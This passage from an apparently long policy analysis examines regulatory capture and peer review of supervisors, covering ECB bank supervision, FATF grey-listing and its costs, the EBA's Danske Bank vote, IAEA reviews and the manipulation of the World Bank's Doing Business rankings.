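This increase roughly cancelled an earlier advantage. Under national supervision, the larger banks had reported risk weights 8.2 points lower than smaller banks for the same borrower, even though their loss rates on those loans were higher. If supervisors had mainly wanted to protect a weak local economy, Haselmann and colleagues would have expected similar favour for banks with heavy losses, but they found none. The German result therefore fits capture by large banks better than the American one does. It does not prove capture, since large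 banks might also have won approval for low risk weights because their models were harder to challenge.

Because large banks differ from small ones in many ways, and other changes could have affected them in 2014, Haselmann and colleagues also compared large banks with one another. A bank with subsidiaries elsewhere in the euro area has more foreign supervisors on its joint team than a similar bank with subsidiaries outside the euro area. Banks whose teams had a smaller share of domestic supervisors reported higher risk weights.

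Defenders of local supervision can answer that stricter supervision is not necessarily more accurate, and the German data partly support them. The ECB seems to have removed a bias but lost some local knowledge. For safer loans, the models of ECB-supervised banks became worse at distinguishing borrowers who would default from those who would not, while the models of banks that stayed under national supervision improved. The spread of estimated default probabilities at the ECB-supervised banks also narrowed by 6% relative to the nationally supervised banks, as one would expect if supervisors pushed estimates up without knowing much about individual borrowers.

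### Where national and industry influence remains

The joint teams include domestic supervisors to keep that knowledge, but this also gives the old supervisor a say in what the ECB learns. A team leader from abroad may depend on domestic colleagues to explain the bank's history and local law. If those colleagues approved a doubtful practice years earlier, they have the same reason to stay quiet about it as the Spanish supervisors had.

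National authorities' discretion can also undermine rules set above the state in practice, as Mosk (2021) concluded in *Supranational rules, national discretion*. The paper studied how these authorities responded when the EBA raised capital requirements in 2011. Banks could meet the target with new equity or with a more generous calculation of the capital they already had.

Another gap is that smaller banks remain under the national supervisors whose leniency prompted the reform. Garicano wanted the new supervisor to cover essentially all banks, because many small lenders can fail together, as the cajas did. Haselmann and colleagues found that ECB-supervised banks cut lending to the same company by about 10% more than other banks, and that risky loans and bonds moved towards the smaller banks. A small bank is easier to close than a large one, but small banks now hold more of the risk.

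Moving supervision to the ECB also gives the largest banks a single supervisor to lobby, and if they succeeded, the effects would spread across the euro area. The ECB has interests of its own, since it sets monetary policy and lends to the banks it supervises. Outside bodies still scrutinize it. The European Court of Auditors' report on it, *Single Supervisory Mechanism* (2016), is subtitled "Good start but further improvements needed", and the IMF also assesses the euro area. Neither the Court nor the IMF can overrule the ECB's decisions about a bank.

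## FATF mutual evaluations

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) leaves national supervisors in charge, as the IAEA and the IMF do, but it also publishes a list of countries with weak controls on money laundering. The euro area, by contrast, removed the largest banks from the supervision of lenient national authorities. Banks and investors read FATF's list, and a listed country may lose foreign money until its controls improve.

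The legal publication Lawfare describes FATF as a 65-person body in Paris. FATF writes the international standard and evaluates its own members, while regional bodies evaluate most other countries against the same standard. FATF (2026) counts more than 200 jurisdictions in the whole network.

### How an evaluation works

Assessors give each country two sets of grades. For technical compliance, they check whether it has the laws and institutions that FATF's 40 Recommendations require, and grade it on each Recommendation from compliant to non-compliant. For effectiveness, they judge how well its system works in 11 areas, which FATF calls immediate outcomes, and grade each one high, substantial, moderate or low. Two of the 11 cover supervision, one for banks and other financial firms and one for businesses such as law firms and estate agents. Both combine the supervisor's work with the firms'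 own precautions, so readers cannot tell from a low grade which was at fault.

The procedures in FATF (2024) give the host much less control than an IRRS mission does. A member cannot decline an evaluation and must prove that its system works. FATF's president confirms a team of five or six assessors, mostly officials from other members, with at least one expert each in law, finance and law enforcement. Every member must supply people for this work, and any member that has not supplied enough by June 2031 will have to pay.

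About six months before the visit, the assessors draft a note on which areas deserve more or less attention. They try to agree on it with the country being evaluated but have the final say. They can draw on credible outside sources, which they list in the report, and other governments can tell them how well the country cooperates in investigations. They grade most of the laws from documents, so they can use the visit mainly to assess effectiveness.

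The visit usually lasts 13 to 16 working days. Assessors should be able to meet private firms without officials present if the officials might inhibit discussion. These private meetings are a good way to learn how often a supervisor inspects a bank and what it asks for. But a bank has little reason to complain about a lenient supervisor, so the meetings are more likely to reveal excessive supervision than capture.

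At least 29 weeks pass between the assessors' visit and the plenary debate. During that time, the host comments on two drafts and meets the assessors in person, and three outside reviewers check the second draft. FATF then sends the report to all delegations for written comments, and the co-chairs of its evaluations working group choose the key issues for debate, usually five and at most seven. The plenary, a meeting of member governments, discusses the report for three or four hours and can change it only by consensus. A host that wants a better grade therefore has to persuade the assessors before the plenary or get the member governments to agree to the change.

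FATF publishes every report, normally within six weeks of adoption. A country that prevents timely publication becomes a candidate for the public list, whereas a country reviewed by the IAEA can keep its report confidential.

### What the standard requires of supervisors

FATF's standard covers the independence of financial intelligence units in more detail than that of supervisors. A financial intelligence unit receives reports of suspicious transactions from banks and passes its analysis to investigators. According to *Recommendation 29*, published by FATF's Caribbean counterpart, CFATF, the unit must be able to obtain and use its resources "free from any undue political, government or industry influence or interference". It also needs enough money and staff to secure its autonomy.

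The interpretive note to Recommendation 26 requires financial supervisors to have adequate resources and enough operational independence to ensure freedom from undue influence, but it does not mention influence from industry. Neither text sets a minimum term for the head of the agency or limits moves between the agency and the firms it oversees. The Basel Core Principles are stricter on industry interference and on the head's term.

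Under Recommendation 28, the standard also lets a country leave the supervision of lawyers, accountants and similar professions to a self-regulatory body, an arrangement that would fail most tests of independence from industry. Such a body is made up of members of the profession and often represents the profession's interests too. The country must ensure that the body can make its members comply, and assessors may mark the country down if the body rarely punishes anyone, but they cannot treat self-regulation itself as a breach.

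### Follow-up and the two lists

The grades in a report determine what happens after the plenary adopts it. Six Recommendations count more than the others. They cover the criminal offences of money laundering and terrorist financing, financial sanctions against terrorists, customer checks, record-keeping and the reporting of suspicious transactions.

| Track | Grades that lead to it | What follows |
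|---|---|---|
| Regular follow-up | None of those below | The country reports on its own progress after three years |
| Enhanced follow-up | Any one of: 5 partially compliant grades; 1 non-compliant grade; a partially compliant grade on one of the six; moderate effectiveness in 6 areas; low effectiveness in 1 area | Foreign experts analyse its progress after three years |
| Review for listing | Any one of: 15 grades of partially compliant or worse; 3 such grades among the six; low or moderate effectiveness in 9 areas, with at least 2 low; low effectiveness in 6 areas | The country usually has one year to improve before FATF considers listing it |

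If a country on the third track has not done enough after its year, FATF draws up a plan with deadlines and asks the government to commit to it. FATF then publicly adds the country to its list of jurisdictions under increased monitoring, known as the grey list, which it updates three times a year. If the government refuses to commit or makes too little progress, FATF issues a second statement asking members to tell their banks to take extra care with that country. After that, FATF may call for countermeasures. Countries subject to such a call for action are on the black list, which in February 2021 contained only Iran and North Korea.

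These rules are poorly suited to exposing a captured supervisor, because none of the six weightier Recommendations concerns supervision. Suppose a country receives low grades for both areas of supervision, substantial grades for the other nine, and good grades for its laws. It would go into enhanced follow-up but stay off the grey list, which would require low or moderate grades in seven more areas, or low grades in four more. Other governments can nominate a country for review outside these thresholds, but that depends on their willingness to do so. A country with a captured bank supervisor but an otherwise competent state is therefore unlikely to face FATF's main penalty.

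### How much a listing costs

The political scientist Julia Morse gives the best-known account of why FATF's lists matter in her book *The Bankers' Blacklist*. According to a summary in International Law Reporter (2022), banks around the world respond to the list by moving resources and services away from the countries on it. Banks in those countries then find it harder to borrow abroad, so they press their own government for new laws.

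In this account the industry lobbies for more regulation of itself, the reverse of what happened in Japan and Ireland. But it does so to get the country off the list, and it will support whatever FATF asks for. A bank may back a new statute on customer checks and still resist a supervisor that fines it for breaking that statute.

Kida and Paetzold (2021), in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, an IMF working paper, produced the largest estimate of the damage. They used quarterly data on 89 mostly emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017. Their model was roughly:

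capital inflow = effect of listing + other influences + a constant for each country

The other influences include interest rates, growth and a country's credit rating, and including every candidate would make the estimates unreliable. Kida and Paetzold therefore used lasso, a machine-learning method that drops variables that add little to the prediction. Capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6% of GDP when FATF grey-listed a country. For a country with an annual GDP of $100 billion, or $25 billion a quarter, this would mean about $1.9 billion less in a quarter. Direct investment, portfolio investment and other inflows, such as bank loans, each fell by about 3% to 4% of GDP.

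Kida and Paetzold review earlier studies, most of which found less of an effect. Kudrle; Farias and de Almeida; Balakina and colleagues; Collin and colleagues; and Morse looked at different countries and kinds of money.

| Study | Sample | Effect of listing |
|---|---|---|
| Kudrle (2009) | 38 tax havens, 2000–2007 | Little systematic effect on bank flows |
| Farias and de Almeida (2014) | 36 Latin American and Caribbean countries, 2000–2006 | Direct investment lower by 0.3–0.4% of GDP |
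| Balakina and colleagues (2016) | 126 countries, 2000–2015 | More money leaving through banks, no significant change in money arriving |
| Collin and colleagues (2016) | Payments on the SWIFT bank network, 2004–2014 | 7–10% fewer payments sent to listed countries |
| Morse (2019) | 39 countries, 10 of them listed, 2010–2015 | Bank inflows lower by 15–16% |
| Kida and Paetzold (2021) | 89 countries, 2000–2017 | Inflows lower by 7.6% of GDP |

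The most recent study, *Do Warnings Change Behavior* (Verastegui Lira, 2026), reports that inflows fall by 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points when FATF lists a country, far less than the IMF paper's estimate. Countries recover only 40% to 70% of the loss after FATF removes them from the list, perhaps because foreign banks are slow to reopen accounts they have closed.

One reason for the disagreement is that listing seldom comes as a surprise. A country knows its grades more than a year in advance, and Kida and Paetzold found that money began to leave several quarters before the announcement. Political or economic trouble may also both weaken a government's financial controls and frighten investors. Kida and Paetzold controlled for many such factors, but 7.6% is a very large effect for a statement that requires no one to act. Their quarterly figures also show inflows recovering after the initial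 fall, so part of the drop may be an overreaction.

Case-Ruchala and Nance (2020), in *FATF blacklists don't work the way you think they do*, re-ran the models behind the claim that markets enforce the list and called the evidence mixed. Listing probably does some economic harm, at least to payments and bank lending, but the amount is unclear. The threat could still work if finance ministers believe the higher estimates, and ignoring those estimates would be a considerable risk.

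### Bulgaria from listing to removal

Bulgaria shows how the process deals with a supervisor's weakness. MONEYVAL, the regional body for Council of Europe countries that are not FATF members, evaluates Bulgaria. In October 2023 the government made a high-level commitment to work with both bodies on its weaknesses, and FATF put the country on the grey list.

Part of the plan required Bulgaria to introduce risk-based supervision of postal money transfers, currency exchange and estate agents, in which the authorities spend most of their effort on the firms that criminals are most likely to use. Bulgaria also had to control who could enter the market in cryptocurrency services and postal money transfers. In June 2026, FATF (2026) made an initial determination that Bulgaria had substantially completed the plan, including "initial implementation" of the new supervision.

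FATF then had to confirm the reforms on site. These visits normally last two days and are made by a team of at least five people who have followed the country throughout. The team meets the authorities, private firms and a minister, and checks that the reforms are in place and likely to last. *International cooperation*, a page by the Finnish financial supervisor FIN-FSA, lists Bulgaria among the countries that FATF later removed from the grey list. FATF removed Bulgaria in October 2026, three years after listing it.

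FATF publicly named a specific weakness, kept the country on the list until it acted, and sent people to check. The IAEA's 2007 mission to Japan led to nothing comparable. However, nothing in FATF's statement suggests that the Bulgarian authorities were captured, and the weakness could have come from a lack of staff or interest. The reforms also show only that supervision had begun. It is much harder to establish in two days whether a supervisor will stand up to a firm with powerful friends, and currency exchanges and estate agents are less intimidating to supervise than a country's largest bank.

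### The gap between law and practice

Most countries now do much better at writing FATF standards into law than at applying them. FATF's *Report on the State of Effectiveness and Compliance with the FATF Standards* (2022) found that 76% of countries had satisfactorily implemented the 40 Recommendations in their laws and regulations, up from 36% in 2012. JD Supra, a legal news service, lists poor awareness of risk outside the financial sector, secrecy about who really owns companies, and weak investigation and prosecution as particular difficulties in practice.

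A parliament can quickly give a supervisor the power to fine banks, and the country's technical grade may rise as a result. The effectiveness grade depends on whether the supervisor inspects risky banks and penalises them when necessary. A captured supervisor could have an excellent statute and seldom use it, so good technical grades combined with poor effectiveness grades are a reason to look for capture. They are not proof, since a new or underfunded agency would get the same combination.

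The follow-up rules probably widen the gap. Between evaluations, a country can ask FATF to raise its technical grades after it changes the law, but its effectiveness grades stay the same until the next full evaluation. In regular follow-up, the country also reports on its practical progress, but nobody analyses that report, and FATF publishes only its analysis of the legal changes. A minister who wants a visible improvement before an election therefore has more to gain from passing a law, which critics have long called reform on paper, than from sending out more inspectors.

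*Global Surveillance of Dirty Money* (2014), by Terence Halliday, Michael Levi and Peter Reuter, raised the more basic objection that evaluations had not established whether compliance with the standard reduces money laundering, or whether the benefits justify the costs. Nobody has a reliable figure for how much money criminals launder, so assessors cannot directly check whether it has fallen. The effectiveness grades partly address this objection, but the country being evaluated supplies most of the statistics and case studies behind them, and it will naturally choose cases that went well.

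This objection is weaker for supervision than for crime, because an assessor can count a supervisor's inspections and penalties without knowing how much money criminals launder. The IMF could have done this in Ireland.

FATF has changed its procedures partly in response to the previous round of evaluations. The new round began in 2024, and FATF (2022) sets a six-year cycle and gives countries three years to correct their main weaknesses. Assessors now select priority actions, normally two or three for each area with a low or moderate grade, and FATF's president sends the list to the responsible minister. FATF also wants more attention to major risks and less to lower-risk areas where investigations and convictions are easier to obtain, which suggests that some countries had been pursuing easy cases.

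If a member in enhanced follow-up has not largely completed its priority actions after three years, FATF sends a high-level mission to meet its ministers. It can then issue a public statement and eventually consider suspending the country's membership. A country with a low grade for supervision alone therefore now faces some pressure, even though it stays off the grey list. The priority actions still have to address the right problems. Hiring more inspectors is easier to verify than ending deference to the largest banks, and a government could do the first without the second.

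### The burden on poorer countries

Poorer countries have complained that the lists harm them most. The grey list of February 2021 contained 19 jurisdictions, including Burkina Faso, Uganda and Yemen, and no member of the G7. Weak institutions may explain much of this, and so may political bargaining over who is listed. A small country with few foreign banks can suffer badly if one of them leaves, and because recovery after delisting is slow, the harm continues after the country has complied.

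FATF responded by revising the thresholds. It now gives priority to its own members, to high-income countries, and to others with more than $10 billion in broad money, which is roughly cash plus bank deposits. Poorer countries below that figure normally go into a pool where their regional body follows their progress, though FATF can still take up a case. A country above the threshold that the UN classes as least developed can also stay in the pool if the reviewing governments agree that it poses no significant risk. Otherwise it usually gets two years to improve instead of one.

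FATF removed Burkina Faso, Mozambique, Nigeria and South Africa from the list in October 2025 (FATF, 2025). It added Kuwait and Papua New Guinea in February 2026 (FATF, 2026), and Bosnia and Herzegovina and Iraq in June 2026 (FATF, *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring*, 2026). Kuwait is rich and South Africa is a FATF member, so neither wealth nor membership guarantees that a country will stay off the list.

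It is too early to judge the new round by its effect on the lists. FATF adopted the first two reports, on Belgium and Malaysia, in October 2025, followed by Austria, Italy and Singapore in February 2026 and Canada and Türkiye in June. Even a country with very poor grades would normally have a year to improve, and FATF would consider its progress at the next meeting after that. Under the 2024 procedures, neither Belgium nor Malaysia could reach the grey list through its grades before February 2027.

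## Leniency, politics and promotional mandates among reviewers

FATF can adopt grades that a host dislikes, but the officials who propose and approve them come from other member governments, which will later be assessed themselves. Most peer reviews work this way. A reviewer may recognise a weak regulator and still write a mild report, because a harsh one could invite retaliation or embarrass an ally. The organisation that sends the reviewer may also depend on the host's goodwill, or have a duty to promote the industry concerned. Outsiders can rarely tell a deliberately lenient report from an honest mistake, as the IAEA's 2007 finding on Japan showed. Much of the best evidence therefore comes from cases where someone later obtained the votes or the data.

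### When today's reviewer is tomorrow's host

A simple repeated game shows when a reviewer has reason to stay silent. Suppose that reporting a weakness candidly brings the reviewer a gain b straight away. This might be professional credit, or a lower risk that a badly supervised foreign bank will fail and cause losses at home. Candour also costs the reviewer c in every later round, because the offended host and its friends will look harder for faults in the reviewer's own country. The reviewer cares less about costs that are further off, and so multiplies the next round's cost by a discount factor d, which lies between 0 and 1, the following round's by d², and so on. The total cost of candour is then:

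cd + cd² + cd³ + … = cd/(1−d)

The reviewer is candid only if b is greater than cd/(1−d), which is the same as d < b/(b+c). If b = 3 and c = 1, the threshold is d = 0.75. When d is 0.8, the later losses add up to 0.8/0.2 = 4, which is more than b, so the reviewer does better by staying silent. When d is 0.7, they add up to 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, and the reviewer does better by being candid.

The discount factor d reflects how likely the two sides are to meet again as well as how patient they are. It is low for an expert who joins one mission and then retires, and high for agency heads who sit on the same committee for years. The close relationships that help regulators learn from one another therefore also make silence more attractive.

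In this version of the game, the host never forgives and can always retaliate. Relaxing either assumption changes the answer, even when d is 0.8.

| Assumption (b = 3, c = 1) | Total cost of candour | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| d = 0.7, retaliation in every later round | 2.3 | Candour |
| d = 0.8, retaliation in every later round | 4 | Silence |
| d = 0.8, but the host can retaliate in only one later round in four, on average | 1 | Candour |
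| d = 0.8, but the host retaliates only in the next round | 0.8 | Candour |

Reciprocity can also make reviewers stricter. *The authority of peer reviews among states in the global governance of corruption* (Jongen, 2018) draws on 45 interviews and a survey of officials involved in three anti-corruption reviews. Some interviewees said that delegates whose own countries had received a tough recommendation could insist that others be treated no more leniently. If enough members behave like this, a state gains little by reviewing others leniently.

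### The Danske Bank vote

From 2007 to 2015, about €200 billion of suspicious payments passed through the Estonian branch of Danske Bank, Denmark's largest bank. In September 2018 the European Commission asked the European Banking Authority (EBA) to investigate whether the Danish and Estonian supervisors had broken EU law. The EBA's board of national supervisors would make the final decision, which meant judging two of their colleagues. The call for candidates for the panel that would handle the case "did not generate any interest", according to the EBA's *Final minutes BoS meeting 19-20 February 2019* (2019).

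The panel eventually consisted of the interim chair and six board members from countries with no part in the case. EBA staff identified four breaches of EU banking and money-laundering law between 2007 and 2014, and the panel sent the board a draft recommendation based on them. In a 2021 report, the European Court of Auditors judged the staff's investigation comprehensive. It also found written evidence of attempts to lobby panel members while they were deliberating.

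The EBA's board met in Paris on 16 April 2019. The Danish and Estonian members argued against the draft and then voted on it. The EBA kept the count secret for two and a half years. Thirteen authorities voted against the draft, only France voted in favour, and the other 14 abstained or were absent, according to MLex's *Danske laundering probe saw Danish, Estonian supervisors vote on their own case* (2021). At least five of the panel's six board members therefore did not support the draft their own panel had put forward.

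Members gave legal reasons for rejecting it, some of them respectable. According to the European Banking Authority's *Board of Supervisors meeting* (2019), they questioned whether EU law gave supervisors clear enough duties, and they worried about judging old conduct by current standards. Some panel members had doubts about the short timetable. The interim chair told the Commission, in the European Banking Authority's *Request to investigate a possible breach of Union law* (2019), that a number of members accepted with hindsight that both supervisors had failed in some respects, but did not think these failings broke the law. Jesper Berg, head of the Danish supervisor, told MLex that the "massive vote" showed there had been no breach. The Estonian supervisor said it had ordered Danske to improve its controls in 2015 and had later shut down the branch.

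The minutes also suggest reciprocity. Several members, evidently imagining themselves in the same position, observed that similar criticism could apply to other supervisors whose banks had failed or had broken the rules on a large scale. Many wanted the EBA to focus on improving supervision instead of investigating past failures, and some suggested a peer review, which could raise concerns without finding that anybody had broken the law. Earlier in the same meeting, the board had approved Berg for a second term on the EBA's management board. This was not improper, but it illustrates how closely the members would keep working together whatever they decided about Denmark.

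The 13 votes against do not show whether supervisors doubted the legal case or feared a precedent, since either reason would have led to the same vote. The abstentions may be more informative. Twelve countries abstained, including Germany, Ireland and the United Kingdom, according to Vixio's *Estonia And Denmark Regulators Helped Vote Down EBA's Proposal* (2021). A member convinced the case was weak could have voted against it. Some who abstained may have been undecided, but others may have thought the finding justified and preferred not to say so in front of the two colleagues concerned.

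The same board had been willing to find fault a year earlier. In July 2018 it issued a recommendation against Malta over the supervision of Pilatus Bank, another case of alleged money laundering. However, the Maltese authority at fault was the country's financial intelligence unit, and a different agency held Malta's seat on the board. The European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Banking Authority's refusal to grant public access* records that the EBA relied on this distinction to defend the Maltese member's right to vote. The ombudsman, Emily O'Reilly, replied that members have an incentive to protect national interests whichever agency is at fault. She was probably right about the Maltese member, but the other members are likely to find it easier to criticise an agency whose head is not in the room than to criticise a colleague.

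The Danske vote also affected two other Commission requests concerning money laundering. The EBA declined to open a formal investigation in either case because it saw no substantial prospect of proceeding after the vote. It took 13 months to answer one request and 26 months to answer the other.

### How states treat allies and rivals

National supervisors in the EU are mostly on friendly terms, but in a worldwide review, governments may also use their comments to help allies or hurt rivals. The UN's Universal Periodic Review examines every member state's human rights record and lets any other government make recommendations. Terman and Byun (2021), in *Punishment and Politicization in the International Human Rights Regime*, used its records to test the common belief that states condemn adversaries and spare friends whatever the violation. They found instead that states tend to criticise adversaries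 on sensitive matters that threaten the reviewed government's power or legitimacy, and to raise safer subjects with friends.

A friendly review can contain many accurate recommendations and still avoid the most important problem. Reviewers of a nuclear or financial regulator can safely discuss staff training and emergency plans, but saying that a government lets an industry control its own supervisor comes close to accusing that government of misconduct. The number of recommendations is therefore a poor guide to how strict the reviewers were, and readers learn more by checking which subjects the report omits.

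Rivals have more reason to raise capture, but the host can dismiss them as hostile. Criticism from an ally tends to have more influence, although allies criticise less. Money can also make reviewers more lenient. In the UN process, Chinese development finance appears to have this effect only on governments that are neither close to China nor distant from it. Close governments are lenient anyway, and distant ones stay critical even if they receive the finance.

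A powerful state can also refuse to take part, and a review body that wants it to return has a motive to be lenient. The United States announced a boycott in August 2025 and did not appear for its human rights review on 7 November, according to CGLJ's *United States Opts Out of Universal Periodic Review* (2025). The Human Rights Council then urged it to cooperate again, aiming to hold the review in November 2026.

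FATF's decisions on its grey list have caused similar disputes. It listed Pakistan in June 2018. By June 2021 Pakistan had completed 26 of the 27 items in its action plan, but FATF kept it on the list. A month later India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, told members of the governing party that Pakistan was on the list because of the Indian government's efforts. Pakistan's foreign ministry replied that this confirmed its long-standing complaint about India's role in FATF.

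Jaishankar's remark is good evidence that India tried to use the FATF list against Pakistan, but weaker evidence that it succeeded. A minister addressing party members has reason to exaggerate, and India could not have listed Pakistan unless other members agreed. The item Pakistan had not completed was also important, because it concerned the investigation and prosecution of senior figures in terrorist groups under UN sanctions. FATF removed Pakistan from the list in October 2022. Even if every grade was fair, the remark had given Pakistani officials an excuse to ignore the grades.

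### Which reviews create pressure

A politically biased review can still be effective. In 2015, 272 officials answered Jongen's survey on the OECD's Working Group on Bribery, the Council of Europe's Group of States against Corruption (GRECO), and the review under the UN Convention against Corruption. They rated each from 1 to 4, and a higher score is better in every column.

| Review | Host's control over the report | Peer pressure | Freedom from political bias | Accurate picture of countries' performance |
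|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD Working Group on Bribery | No vote, and the group publishes every report | 2.92 | 2.44 | 2.96 |
| GRECO | No vote, but can refuse publication | 2.69 | 2.97 | 3.07 |
| UN Convention against Corruption | Can block the report or limit publication to a summary | 2.30 | 2.60 | 2.68 |

The OECD group had the worst score for political bias and the best for peer pressure. Officials told Jongen that trade and diplomatic ties came up in its discussions and that friendly states shielded one another from recommendations that would be hard to carry out. Several admitted they had been lenient themselves. But delegates in the group could see the evidence and question the host about it. In the UN review, delegates do not discuss individual country reports, and one official said that "no pressure is exerted".

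These scores measure perceptions, and the differences are modest. Officials who take part in a demanding review may also notice bias more readily because more depends on the result. Still, the comparison suggests that open argument among biased delegates can produce a more accurate report than a polite procedure in which nobody challenges the host. A small group also does not guarantee trust. Officials trusted their fellow delegates about equally in the OECD group, which had 43 members, and the UN review, which had 183.

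Other comparisons, covering reviews of trade, economic policy and human rights, show that pressure depends more on the rules of the review and the participants' willingness to accept pressure than on the subject or the organisation running the review. The founders of a new review can choose its rules, but they will find it harder to change what governments are willing to accept. Several Western European delegates to the UN review wanted it to enforce compliance, whereas delegates from some other regions saw it as mutual learning, with no place for pressure.

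### Reviewers with a duty to promote

The IAEA's statute directs it to "accelerate and enlarge the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity". Critics see a conflict between this duty and candid reviews of nuclear regulators. The agency's own standards require governments to keep regulators separate from promotional interests, and some countries have broken up agencies that both promoted and regulated nuclear energy. In 1974, the US Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission and gave nuclear regulation to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The IAEA still combines promotion and safety under one director general.

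Defenders of the IAEA reply that safety helps promote nuclear energy. After the Fukushima accident, Germany decided to close all its reactors within about a decade, so anyone who wants nuclear energy to grow should want strict regulators everywhere. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, said in 2024 that openness about safety gaps was especially important because the number of new nuclear projects was growing. Defenders also point out that the agency's statute gives it a separate power to set safety standards and that safety has its own department. National regulators, who usually have no duty to promote nuclear energy, make up most of each review team.

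The argument that safety serves promotion is convincing over several decades but less so for a single report. A serious accident is unlikely in any one year, but a finding that a country's regulator is not independent could damage its nuclear programme at once. An organisation that gives less weight to the future might therefore prefer a mild report, much as the reviewer does in the repeated game. Separate standards do not fully answer the charge either. In Japan in 2007, the IAEA team used a standard that was strict about independence from promoters but applied it leniently.

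It is hard to show that the duty to promote caused that leniency. The IMF has no such duty to expand the banking industry, but its assessors were just as impressed by Ireland's bank supervisor in 2006. Shared assumptions and respect for fellow professionals may be enough to produce a mild report. The promotional mandate probably adds to these pressures, and it certainly makes a favourable finding less convincing to anyone who already distrusts the agency.

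The IAEA has also invited a review of its own regulator. Its laboratories use radiation sources, and a regulator on the agency's staff oversees them. An IRRS team examined this arrangement from 30 September to 9 October 2024, the first such mission to an organisation that does not belong to a single state, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA is subject of an IRRS review mission for first time* (2024). The team had ten regulators from ten countries and two IAEA staff members, with an observer from Austria. It found the regulatory programme well established, and advised the IAEA to consider formalising the arrangements that keep the regulator independent and to review whether the regulator had enough staff and money.

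The IAEA deserves credit because Grossi asked for the mission and the agency published awkward advice about itself. But the organisation that runs the laboratories also employs their regulator, which is a closer tie than NISA had with Japan's power companies. IRRS teams normally use "consider" for suggestions, not recommendations, so the team probably thought the agency already complied. The stakes were also low, because the laboratories do research such as insect pest control and no company stood to lose money from a critical finding.

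The World Bank's *Doing Business* shows that higher stakes can lead reviewers to alter their results. The annual report ranked 190 economies by how easy their rules made it to run a business. The Bank's own staff compiled it, so the countries they ranked would not review them in return. In September 2021 the law firm WilmerHale, which the Bank had hired to investigate irregularities in the data, reported that staff had changed the results for some countries. As staff were completing the 2018 edition, China was about to fall from 78th place to 85th, and the Bank wanted its support in negotiations over a capital increase. Staff altered some of the data, and China stayed in 78th place.

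WilmerHale found that the pressure on them had come from aides to the Bank's president and from Kristalina Georgieva, then its chief executive. Georgieva denied acting improperly. By 2021 she headed the IMF, whose board reviewed the allegations and kept her in post. The investigators also found irregular changes to Saudi Arabia's data in the 2020 edition, when the country was paying the Bank for advice. The Bank ended the publication one day after the date of WilmerHale's report.

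The *Doing Business* case is strong evidence that managers may pass a client's displeasure down to the people who write an assessment, although the report did not assess regulators' independence and critics had long complained that it rewarded countries for having fewer rules. The irregularities came to light because employees reported them and others could recalculate the rankings from the data. Nobody can recalculate the judgment that a regulator is "effectively independent", so similar pressure on the text of a peer review would be harder to discover.

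### Remedies and how they have worked

Having permanent staff write the report can weaken reciprocity. In the OECD's reviews of foreign aid, examiners from two member states visit the country under review and give their notes to the secretariat, which drafts the text. Staff have no national agency to protect, but they can still face pressure from senior managers, as at the World Bank, and may defer to powerful members, as IMF staff told the Fund's evaluators. In the Danske case, the EBA's staff did thorough work, but the national supervisors made the final decision. Staff-written reports are therefore most useful where neither members nor senior managers can change the findings.

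Another remedy is to stop hosts from choosing friendly reviewers. *Who Reviews Whom, Where and Why* (Iannantuoni, Dietrich and Reinsberg, 2022) studied the choice of examiners in 516 of the OECD's aid reviews between 1962 and 2020. The secretariat proposes examiners under guidelines on matters such as language, experience and conflicts of interest, and it avoids repeating pairings. Member states can object, so they had room to lobby. But countries were no more likely to have strategic or ideological allies as examiners than expected under the guidelines.

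The hosts had more influence over where examiners went. Examiners visit the donor's capital and look at its projects in one or more of the countries that receive its aid. In the final version of the study, Iannantuoni and colleagues conclude that the choice of where to go also largely followed the secretariat's guidelines, but left some room for the host's preferences. A host that cannot choose its examiners may still steer them towards its better work. The study did not test whether impartially chosen examiners write stricter reports.

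The UN's anti-corruption review goes further and draws lots for the reviewing states, although a host can ask for a new draw up to twice. A lottery among many countries makes it less likely that a host will soon review its reviewer, as in the third row of the table for the repeated game. Many officials told Jongen that the country reviews were technical and free of political bias, with no sign of mutual favours. This is what one would expect from a lottery, but the same review had the lowest scores for accuracy and peer pressure, and impartial reviewers can achieve little if the host can block their report.

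Taking away the host's vote addresses that problem more directly. The OECD's bribery group and GRECO both do this, and officials rated their reports as more accurate than the UN's. Since January 2020, the EBA has barred members with a conflict of interest from both the discussion and the vote. This rule would not have changed the Danske result, because without Denmark and Estonia the board would still have rejected the draft by 11 votes to 1. It might have made the discussion more candid, but colleagues could still have lobbied one another beforehand. The Court of Auditors concluded that the EBA's main governance weaknesses remained after the reform.

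Several groups in the European Parliament had wanted a stronger remedy, an independent executive board to decide cases in which national supervisors had a conflict of interest. Sven Giegold, a Green member of the parliament, writes in *Danske Bank* that member states prevented this because they saw it as a limit on their sovereignty. Giegold had pressed for the investigation and was hardly neutral, but later events support his view that the existing board was a poor judge of its own members. The EU has since set up a separate authority to take over the EBA's work on money laundering.

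Publishing votes and dissents would let outsiders see who had been candid. The EBA resisted this in the Danske case because it feared exposing members to outside pressure, especially from the financial sector. O'Reilly thought secrecy left them more exposed to pressure from the colleagues under investigation. Her argument is stronger than the EBA's when members vote in front of each other. The Danish and Estonian supervisors could see who opposed them, so secrecy did little to protect dissenters from retaliation and denied them public credit.

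There is little direct evidence on whether publication makes reviewers stricter. The EBA released the votes on Danske and Pilatus only as exceptions, and it still maintained that routine disclosure would harm its decisions. The minutes it had published in 2019 included one member's argument for the recommendation, that a finding of breach was a way to identify poor supervision and not a punishment. They did not name the member as France or mention that the two supervisors under investigation had voted. With that information, national parliaments could have asked their own supervisors to explain their votes two and a half years sooner.

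## Shadow reports by civil society

Peer reviewers depend on the host for most of their evidence, and the reviewers' own governments may prefer to avoid awkward subjects. Campaign groups and independent researchers have less to lose by raising them. They often do so in a shadow report, which a non-governmental group submits to supplement or challenge the state's own account. The report's influence depends partly on what the review's rules require reviewers to do with it.

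### How outside evidence enters a review

Shadow reports have a formal place in the UN's Universal Periodic Review of human rights. According to *The Universal Periodic Review* (McMahon, 2013), governments prepare for each review with three documents: the host's own report, a compilation of UN information, and the UN human rights office's summary of submissions from outside groups. They then question the host for three and a half hours. Only governments can make recommendations, so a campaign group needs at least one government to take up its point.

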